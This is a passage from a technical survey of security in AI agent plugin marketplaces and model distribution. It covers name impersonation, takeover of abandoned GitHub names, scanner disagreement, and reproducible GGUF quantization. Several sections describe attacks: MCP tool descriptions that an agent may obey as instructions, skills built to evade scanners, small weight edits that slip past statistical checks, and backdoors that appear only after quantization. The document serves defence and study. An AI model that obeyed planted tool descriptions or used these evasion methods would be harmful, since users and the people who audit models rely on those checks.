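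Claude Code reserves a list of marketplace names for Anthropic, such as `claude-plugins-official`, and blocks imitations such as `official-claude-plugins`. It repeats the check each time it loads a marketplace. Anthropic advises other authors to choose a name that nobody else is likely to use, because a user can't have two marketplaces with the same name. According to its September guide, adding a second one replaced the first. If `mallory` copied the name of `fern-lab`'s marketplace, a user who added the copy could lose the original, and `mail-plugin` would then refer to the plugin listed under that name in `mallory`'s catalog.

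OpenClaw requires the first part of a ClawHub plugin's name to match the account that publishes it, so only the owner of `@fern-lab` can publish `@fern-lab/mail-plugin`. This rule doesn't show that the ClawHub account `@fern-lab` belongs to the people behind `fern-lab` on GitHub, since someone else might have claimed the name on ClawHub first.

OpenClaw settles such disputes by hand. A claimant can offer evidence such as the history of a GitHub organization, control of a web domain, ownership of the same name on npm or PyPI, or a trademark. This evidence is sensible, but the rightful owner has to notice the problem and make a claim, and people may install the other party's plugin in the meantime.

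OpenAI requires developers to complete individual or business verification before listing a plugin in its directory, which displays the verified name. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, though a verified developer can still publish a harmful plugin.

Skills.sh, a marketplace from the software company Vercel, had no login for publishers when Holzbauer and colleagues studied it, so a skill's name was only as trustworthy as the GitHub account behind it. The marketplace indexed a skill after someone downloaded it with the Skills.sh command-line tool, if usage reporting was on. Authors could presumably get their own skills listed by downloading them.

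### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves to each client

In August 2026, representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for plugins. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as clients that can load the format. Each plugin has a small description file, called a manifest, and fixed locations for its skills and MCP settings.

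One security rule in Agent Plugins requires clients to reject any file path in a plugin that leads outside the plugin's folder. The rule covers only the files that come with the plugin and doesn't restrict what a program from the plugin can do once it is running.

The format doesn't include signatures or a way to prove who published a plugin. Kirschner, one of its maintainers, says the group deliberately left both to each client, along with installation, updates and permissions. The manifest can name an author and a source repository, but clients don't have to verify either. They also aren't allowed to reject a manifest just because its repository field doesn't contain a recognizable web address. An impostor could therefore copy `fern-lab`'s manifest word for word and still have a valid plugin.

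Starting with a narrow format was reasonable because the companies involved already installed plugins differently. But one client may now check a plugin strictly while another doesn't check it at all, and the plugin's author can't tell from the format which checks a user's client will run.

The main systems differ in where files come from and what a user can verify:

| | Where the files come from | How someone can fix a version | What helps verify the files |
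| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code marketplaces | Usually a Git repository | A commit hash for each plugin, but only a branch or tag for the catalog | The commit hash, or an optional hash for a zip file |
| ClawHub | ClawHub's own copy | The user can freeze an installed skill | Hashes for some plugin archives; signing of skills was only a proposal in May 2026 |
| Skills.sh | GitHub | The marketplace keeps no copy of its own | The name of the GitHub repository |
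| Agent Plugins 1.0 | Each client decides | Each client decides | Each client decides |

ClawHub has a command for pinning a skill, which stops updates from replacing the copy already on the user's computer. Pinning keeps a good copy in place but can't verify that the first download was good.

For plugins that come with a special archive, OpenClaw compares the download with a hash from ClawHub and records the hash for later updates. As with checksums on a release page, an intruder who controls ClawHub could replace both the archive and its hash.

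Some projects sign their software outside the plugin system. Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, treats a signed source archive as its official release, and its marketplace entries point to the matching Git tag. People who install it from a marketplace get files from the tag, so they don't benefit from the archive's signature unless they compare those files with the archive.

### Pinned plugins that call outside servers

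Pinning a plugin doesn't pin the services it uses. If `mail-plugin` connects to an MCP server at `mail.example.com`, the plugin's commit hash covers that address but not what the server sends back. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator can change the server's responses without a commit, a review or an automated test.

Those changes can affect an agent's behavior as well as data. Koc and colleagues explain that MCP servers describe their tools in ordinary language, and an agent may follow such a description as an instruction. A server could offer a harmless description while people review the plugin and a harmful one later.

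Agent Plugins 1.0 requires encrypted connections to servers outside the user's computer. Encryption prevents others from altering a server's responses in transit, but the server's operator can still change them. A client could require the user's approval again whenever a tool's description changed, but this wouldn't reveal a change in the tool's behavior.

A server that runs locally can also change while the plugin stays the same. The format lets a plugin start a program already on the user's computer, such as `npx`, which can download and run an npm package. The plugin's hash then covers the command but not the package. Authors can avoid this by including the server program in the plugin, where the hash covers it.

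### Skills that point to abandoned GitHub names

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether attackers could take over skills by claiming GitHub account names that their owners had given up. They collected skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, then removed duplicates by comparing content hashes, which left 238,180 unique skills.

The collection showed that links to skills go out of date quickly. The marketplaces listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the linked repositories, and 188 other repositories had become private or required a login.

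As with models on Hugging Face, a link to an abandoned account name can be dangerous, while a broken link only causes the installation to fail. After an owner renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects requests for the old address. If someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository, the redirect ends and the marketplace sends users to the new owner's files. GitHub permanently retires some repository names, but only if the repository had enough downloads before the rename.

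The researchers registered the abandoned account names to find out which names were still available. They entered the old repository names on GitHub without creating the repositories, which showed whether GitHub would allow those names and left the existing redirects working. They kept the account names of the vulnerable skills so nobody else could take them.

| | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
| --- | --- | --- |
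| Vulnerable repositories | 5 | 2 |
| Skills that pointed to them | 77 | 44 |
| Stars of the most popular repository | 48 | 159 |

In total, 121 skills were open to takeover. Most had few users. On Skills.sh, which publishes download counts, the median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032. The researchers showed that an attacker could have claimed these names but don't report that anyone had.

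The true number is probably higher. Registering GitHub accounts can't be automated, so the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. Many repositories have fewer. In a sample of repositories with suspicious-looking skills, 43.4% had none. The untested skills may have few users, but an agent that searches for skills by description may still choose an unpopular one.

The researchers recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does. A renamed GitHub account then can't change what users receive. A marketplace could instead store the hash of each listed commit, but users would still depend on GitHub to keep the original files available.

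### Why estimates of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of the share of malicious or dangerous skills range from below 1% to almost half. According to Koc and colleagues, the security company Koi Research audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Some installed programs that steal passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Koi later raised its count to 824 as ClawHub grew.

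Other studies, most of them summarized by Holzbauer and colleagues, counted different things:

| Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills that Koi Research found malicious | 11.9% |
| 3,984 on ClawHub and Skills.sh | Skills with a critical security flaw, including malware | 13.4% |
| 31,132 on two other marketplaces | Skills with a security vulnerability | 26.1% |
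| 40,285 on Skills.sh | Skills with a critical flaw | 9% |
| ClawHub, March 2026 | Skills that the marketplace's own scans flagged | 46.8% |
| 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious | 0.3% |

A skill can be vulnerable without being malicious. For example, an honest author may handle a password carelessly. A figure for flaws should therefore be higher than a figure for malware, even if both come from the same set of skills.

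The result in the last row depends heavily on which categories are counted. ClawHub's review classified 206 of the 67,453 skills as malicious and another 25,504 as suspicious. Counting both groups would raise the rate from 0.3% to 38.1%. Koc and colleagues warn against combining them, because "suspicious" can simply mean that a skill has broad access that is poorly explained.

Koi audited ClawHub when it was much smaller, and a campaign that uploads hundreds of malicious skills has a larger effect on the percentage in a small registry. ClawHub also removes malicious skills, so a later snapshot could miss many that people had already installed. The drop from 12% to 0.3% therefore doesn't prove that ClawHub became 40 times safer. Koi's count is better evidence that real attacks happened, while the later figure describes what one automated system concluded about the skills available on one day.

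### Checking a skill against its repository

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raised many false alarms because they looked at each skill in isolation. A skill that searches a computer for passwords looks dangerous by itself, but it might be a normal part of a security testing tool. The researchers therefore checked whether flagged skills fitted the repositories around them:

1. They selected skills that two scanners had both flagged: Cisco's skill scanner, at a high or critical level, and their own scanner based on the language model GPT-5.3. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository.
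2. They left out ClawHub skills, which had no GitHub repository to examine, and skills that sat at the top level of a repository.
3. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and managed to download 2,887.
4. A language model compared each skill with the repository's README and up to three of its code files. The researchers also scored the repository's age, size, activity and popularity.

They combined the results as

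context score = 0.7 × code score + 0.3 × repository score

A low score meant the repository gave little support for the skill, not that the skill was malicious. The average score was 58.5, and 4.2% of the pairs scored below 40.

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. This is the share of a sample that two scanners had already flagged, although the paper's abstract could be read as giving the share of all 238,180 skills. The figure also excludes ClawHub, where Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills.

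The 0.52% figure also includes only cases in which the skill matched the repository's code, and the repository looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. It might therefore exclude a malicious skill added to an otherwise respectable project.

As a check, two researchers read 20 randomly chosen flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers considered the other 18 harmless. This supports the view that most alerts were false, but the sample is too small to confirm a figure as low as 0.52%. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would have contained no malicious ones about one time in twenty.

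Checking a skill's repository context works less well against impersonation, because an attacker who copies a whole project or takes over its name controls that context as well as the skill. The researchers acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build a repository that looks harmless. Their check is still useful for sorting thousands of alerts, and it costs about one cent per skill.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

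Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared three scanners on the 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs and website reputation services. The static scanner searches the files for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model and fixed rules to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

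| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static scanner | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% |
| At least one | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one. Koc and colleagues measured the agreement between two scanners, A and B, by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

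J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, J is 3,286 / 34,795, or about 0.09. SkillSpector flagged about six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so J would have been only 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did.

If the two scanners had worked independently, they would both have flagged about 2,545 of the same skills, but they both flagged 3,286. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners. The scanners therefore agree slightly more often than chance would predict, but a flag from one is weak evidence that another will flag the same skill.

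This is partly because antivirus programs look for known malware in files, while SkillSpector warns about broad access even when the reason for it is openly stated. For example, one harmless skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. ClawHub's review found it clean, but SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100.

Koc and colleagues also report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. The comparison is unfair to SkillSpector, which had results for only those 14 skills, though Koc and colleagues take it as a sign that the tools detect different kinds of danger.

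The figure for VirusTotal also doesn't measure how much malware it catches. A language model receives the scanners' results and makes ClawHub's final decision, so a VirusTotal warning could have influenced the verdict it seems to confirm. A fair test would need people to classify a sample of skills without seeing any scanner's result. Koc and colleagues suggest human review as a next step.

Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on Skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills and flagged 8,402 between them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

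### Evading the scanners

Malicious skills are harder for scanners to catch when they are designed to evade them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes four malicious skills that the company's researchers made to test scanners. The researchers got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three of the services that Skills.sh uses. Three of the skills took less than an hour to design and build, and the fourth took a few hours.

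Like real attackers, the researchers could study a scanner or run it repeatedly, and change the skill until it passed. Trail of Bits sent Cisco improvements that would block some of the tricks, but not the one that relied on persuasive wording.

Trail of Bits concludes that the scanners "don't work", which goes further than its evidence. Four successful evasions show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how many ordinary malicious skills the scanners stop. A scanner can still be useful against attackers who reuse known malware, though a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

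Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files alter how another program runs, which helps them work in a restricted environment. The same behavior would be alarming in a skill from an unknown publisher. A scanner that takes written explanations into account may pass a malicious skill with a false one, but without them it will flag Anthropic's skills. Knowing who published a skill helps distinguish these cases in a way that further scanning can't.

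Trail of Bits advises organizations to choose a limited set of skills, pin their versions and control who can update them. Claude Code lets administrators restrict which marketplaces employees can use. But Anthropic notes that this setting checks only the marketplace, so an approved marketplace can still list a plugin from any repository.

Anthropic runs automated safety checks on third-party plugins for its community marketplace, and the catalog pins each plugin to a commit hash. If that hash identifies the commit Anthropic checked, the plugin's author can't swap in a different version later. An attacker would have to get a malicious commit through the checks or use a plugin that later fetches harmful instructions from a server.

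## Signed weights and the converted files people run

A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover the smaller, converted copies that many people run. Suppose `fern-lab` signs the weights of `fern-lab/tagger-model`, and a volunteer called `tiny-quants` shrinks the model and publishes it as `tiny-quants/tagger-model-GGUF`. The new file's hash isn't in `fern-lab`'s signed manifest, so verifying the original's signature doesn't verify the copy.

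### How quantization shrinks a model

A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common precision for published models. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, often 2 to 8, so the model fits on smaller computers, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 3.5 GB plus some extra data.

GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights and settings into a single file. It is the format used by llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, is built on llama.cpp. According to *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), registry operators or community volunteers convert models to GGUF. Some developers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, holds an automated process that converts its Granite models.

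The most common GGUF types divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight has a whole-number code. In simplified form:

weight ≈ scale × code

The conversion program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text, which makes errors in influential weights count for more. This made-up block has three weights:

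| | Stored with scale 0.10 | Stored with scale 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight 0.12 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.12 = 0.12 |
| Weight −0.31 | −3 × 0.10 = −0.30 | −3 × 0.12 = −0.36 |
| Weight 0.47 | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0014 | 0.0026 |
| The same, if the top weight counts ten times | 0.0050 | 0.0026 |

The program would choose 0.10 without an importance matrix but 0.12 with one that gives the top weight ten times the influence, so the two files would differ. Someone who wants to repeat a conversion therefore needs any importance matrix it used as well as the original weights.

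### What popular repositories disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of 198 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the 200 most downloaded minus two that contained no GGUF weights. To check whether the publisher had recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly, they read the start of each file, where GGUF keeps its settings, and searched the model cards.

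| What an outsider needs | Repositories that provide it |
| --- | --- |
| The original weights, and the importance matrix if there was one | 148 |
| The release of llama.cpp that made the file | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind that copy of llama.cpp | 0 |
| Everything | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes repositories that only link to a base model with public weights. Only 111 of the 148 include a full-precision GGUF file themselves.

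The result of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping and doesn't mean that nobody can reproduce the files. GGUF has no field for the compiler or arithmetic settings, so a file could pass that part of the test only if its model card listed them. An outsider can still try likely settings until the output matches. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 files this way, but they attempted only a few, so the true share of reproducible files is unknown.

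### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tested this on four of the repositories, all from bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository included the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. They rebuilt two files from each, a Q4_K_M version with roughly 4 bits per weight and a Q8_0 version with roughly 8. They compared only the weights, tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the tables of numbers that make up a model), because the conversion program writes a local folder path elsewhere in the file.

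These are the results on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers:

| File | Tensors that matched using the model card alone | Tensors that matched with the missing settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | All |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All |
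| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | All 339 | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | No full match found |

One missing setting was the precision of each tensor. A label such as Q4_K_M stands for a mixture of precisions, and the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than llama.cpp's standard mixture does. The published file lists each tensor's precision, so the researchers could copy the settings from there. All 23 published versions of the smallest model matched when rebuilt with these settings, after none had matched with the label alone.

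The file that never matched came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its calculations to the processor of the computer that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the one the publisher used.

### The compiler setting that removed the differences

The other missing setting concerns rounding. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both operations together and round once. Programmers call the combined version floating-point contraction. With two decimal places, the two methods can give different answers:

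- Rounding twice: 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225, which becomes 1.32. Adding 0.004 gives 1.324, which becomes 1.32.
- Rounding once: 1.3225 + 0.004 = 1.3265, which becomes 1.33.

When two scales are nearly tied, such a difference can make the search choose the other scale, which can change the codes in the block. Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to four GGUF types on an Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. With default settings, three of the four outputs differed between the computers, but all four matched when contraction was turned off.

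Turning it off raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, or about 0.06%. The increase was about the size of the measurement's standard error, so there may be no real loss, although the researchers tested only one model and one type this way. Another developer had already proposed making this setting the default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

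Even with the setting, only five of the eight files matched on the Apple machine, partly because two Q8_0 files stored blocks of zeros with different codes. The codes stand for the same numbers, but the hashes differ, so a complete record should also name the processor type.

The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the text that the publisher had linked to, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The median difference was only 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted file. Publishers therefore have to release the matrix itself, not just describe how they made it.

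### What the converter's signature leaves open

`tiny-quants` could sign the converted file. The signature would show that the file came from `tiny-quants` and that nobody had changed it since, but not that `tiny-quants` had converted `fern-lab`'s weights honestly. If `tiny-quants` added a backdoor during conversion, its signature would still be valid. `fern-lab`'s signature can't verify the conversion either, because it covers only the original files.

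To connect the two, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of their inputs to make this possible:

| Input | What `tiny-quants` would record |
| --- | --- |
| Original weights | The hash of the 16-bit weights |
| Recipe | The precision of each tensor |
| Importance matrix | The hash of the exact file |
| Build environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting |
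| Other contents | The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, the chat template, which formats conversations, and the metadata |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion from this manifest, as people can do with software packages, and publish signed results in a public log like Sigstore's Rekor. Users would check the log instead of rebuilding the file. If the recorded settings allow only one correct output, a single honest rebuilder can expose an incorrect file.

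This seems practical for new files. Conversion with llama.cpp runs on ordinary processors, and Liu and Tsai did their experiments on one Apple computer and one workstation. The larger obstacle is that publishers have to release their inputs, and current standards don't require this. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, records hashes of the original, the converted file and the conversion tool, but doesn't require the importance matrix or a description of the build environment. SLSA's build records have general fields that could hold both.

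The manifest also identifies the inputs but doesn't show that they can be trusted. `tiny-quants` would usually make its own 16-bit copy of `fern-lab`'s weights before shrinking them, so anyone rebuilding the files should check that step too. Liu and Tsai tried this for one repository and reproduced the 16-bit file exactly.

### The cost of checking only a sample

A verifier might hope to save work by checking random parts of the file. Suppose the file has N units, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k different units. The probability of finding at least one altered unit is

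P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from N. The fraction is the chance that every check misses. For a 95% chance of detection, the simpler expression on the right gives

k = (N / m) × ln 20

With 10 altered units in 10,000, that is 1,000 × 3.0, or about 3,000 checks. The exact formula gives fewer, about 2,590, because the verifier never checks the same unit twice. With 3,000 checks, the chance of detection is about 97%.

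| Altered units in 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 100 | About 290 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Spot checks are good at catching careless, widespread changes but are likely to miss a few well-chosen ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and Tsai divide the file into about 27 million units. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks for a 95% chance of detection. The verifier would also have to download the 14 GB of original weights to confirm that the inputs to those checks were genuine, so it makes more sense to repeat the whole conversion.

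### Edits that look like rounding differences

If nobody knows the publisher's exact settings, a verifier can rebuild the file with similar settings and check whether the change in settings could plausibly explain the differences. Liu and Tsai found that this can detect random tampering. In one Q4_K_M file, changing the arithmetic settings altered 0.22% of the weights, each by a tiny amount. Moving a weight's 4-bit code by one step typically changed the weight about 20 times as much.

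But the verifier has to accept any output that honest settings could produce, so an attacker can hide changes within that range. When Liu and Tsai allowed for several possible build environments, they could reliably detect random tampering only if it affected at least about 0.2% of the weights. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, roughly two million edits could escape reliable detection.

A targeted edit can evade a statistical comparison. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes to the weights associated with one word. Each change was too small to stand out, and their statistical tests missed the edit. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact rebuild would have caught the edit, because changing even one weight changes the hash. They therefore recommend exact rebuilding over statistical comparison.

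### Faithful copies of harmful or broken models

Exact rebuilding relies on the original weights being safe, but they may not be, even if tests of them find nothing wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models whose malicious behavior stayed hidden at full precision and appeared after conversion to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF types. The paper reports effects of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

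Such a model would pass every check described so far, because the developer signed the real weights, the converter followed the recipe, and a rebuilder would get the same file. The attack takes some skill, though. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and didn't get a working backdoor.

A faithful copy can also fail to work. Patodiya tested 305 files from the official Ollama library on 164 programming tasks and found seven that solved at most 6. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so those five weren't corrupted. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had four failing versions, all converted without an importance matrix. Adding the matrix raised three of them from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113.

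An earlier version of Patodiya's study called these files defective conversions because they differed from another converter's copies. That converter had used an importance matrix, so the difference came from the conversion method rather than a fault in the files. A verifier could make the same mistake and accuse an honest converter of tampering.

The following table compares three checks on `tiny-quants`' file:

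| What goes wrong | Converter's signature | Exact rebuild | Testing the converted file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief replaces the file after `tiny-quants` signs it | Caught | Caught | Depends on the change |
| `tiny-quants` adds a backdoor | Missed | Caught | Probably missed |
| `fern-lab`'s weights hide a backdoor | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |
| An honest conversion doesn't work | Missed | Missed | Usually caught |

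Patodiya's basic screening test took about 30 seconds per file, so registries have little excuse for not running something like it. Testing for backdoors is much harder because the tester has to guess what triggers them. Testers should run their tests on the converted file, since a backdoor like the one in *Mind the Gap* doesn't show up in the original.

### Repeating a training run

An exact rebuild can only show that a copy is faithful to the original weights. Checking the original weights would mean repeating the training that produced them. Cesarano and Monperrus say that nobody can yet do this bit for bit, partly because of rounding. Processors round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. Small differences build up over millions of steps. If an independent run produces different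 weights, nobody can tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering.

Their claim still holds for outsiders checking most models, but it is too strong as a general rule. *DASH* (2026), a paper on speeding up repeatable training, describes getting identical results across runs as an increasingly standard practice in industry, although it can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model fully repeatable. Repeatability mainly helps the developer, because an outsider would also need the training data, the code and, in many cases, the same hardware.

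Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how their company, Gensyn, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can replay any training step and get exactly the same result, even on a different type of processor. They fixed the order of every addition, the random numbers and the order of the training data. They also published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Repeating the whole run on one computer isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

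An auditor who replays a training step can rule out undisclosed data in that step. Complete coverage matters because an attacker needs only a few examples to plant a backdoor, and an auditor who replays only a sample of steps could miss them, as with converted files. The method also cost about five times as much as ordinary training. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on far less data than a comparable model, and it scores lower on standard tests.

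The cost of replaying training may fall. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors while training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit arithmetic. For larger inputs, each training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't show that the method would work over a full training run. Companies that keep their training data secret still couldn't offer a public replay.

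### AIBoMGen and attestations of training

When outsiders can't repeat the training, they have to rely on someone who attests to how it happened. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that does this. It produces an AI bill of materials, a signed list of what went into a model, much like a list of ingredients:

1. A developer submits a dataset, a model and training settings. The developer can't run custom code on the platform.
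2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. It hashes the inputs, the trained model and the logs.
4. It signs the record with its own key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the files against it.

This is stronger than a model card, where the developer can write anything. The restriction on custom code is essential because a developer who could run any program on the platform might also be able to falsify the record.

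AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression on images or tables, using the TensorFlow library. It can't train a typical language model, and Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that isn't ready for real use. The platform signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole the key could forge a record for any model. It also doesn't check the quality of the data, so it would record a poisoned dataset and sign the result.

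Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. This supports the claim that the overhead is small, but the test varied training time, not file size. Hashing a dataset of many terabytes would take much longer.

The record's value depends on who runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would give users confirmation independent of the developer. If a company ran the platform for its own models, the record would mostly protect against honest mistakes and later tampering. As with TanStack's releases, an attacker who compromised the process could obtain a genuine signature on a malicious result.

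Other systems use special hardware to show which program ran, so users have to trust the hardware maker instead of the platform's operator. Atlas and Laminator use protected areas of a processor, while AICert uses a security chip that records how the computer started. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such hardware is expensive and that researchers have repeatedly extracted information from protected areas. They still plan to add it to AIBoMGen because it could let developers run their own code safely. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a proof that lets the public check what information went into a model without seeing the developer's training method. Companies might be more willing to take part if they can keep that method private.

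An attestation also has to be checked before anyone uses the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that blocks models and other files unless their evidence passes its checks. The paper is a plan for further research, so it outlines how to evaluate such a gate but doesn't show how well one would work.

### Checking the repeatable stages separately

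Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing model production into stages, an approach they call compositional verification. Outsiders would repeat the stages that give the same result every time and compare hashes, so they would need to trust an attestation only for training.

The experiments on conversion and training show how far this could work now:

| Stage | Can an outsider repeat it exactly? | What to rely on |
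| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the data | Often, if the data and code are public | Comparing hashes |
| Training | Rarely, and at a high cost | An attestation, or a replay where the developer supports it |
| Converting to a 16-bit GGUF file | Yes, in the one case Liu and Tsai tested | Comparing hashes |
| Making the importance matrix | Not in Liu and Tsai's attempt | The published file and its hash |
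| Quantization | Yes for most recent files they tested, with the right settings | Comparing hashes |

The proposal is sound, and the conversion stages are the best place to start because they take little compute to repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus list quantization among the stages that are already repeatable, but Liu and Tsai's results show that it is repeatable only if the publisher records the settings. The importance matrix doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it isn't part of the training but outsiders may not be able to reproduce it.

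A verifier also has to confirm that each stage starts with exactly the file that the previous one produced. If the output hash in the attestation for `fern-lab`'s training differs from the input hash in `tiny-quants`' manifest, both records can be correct and still describe different models.
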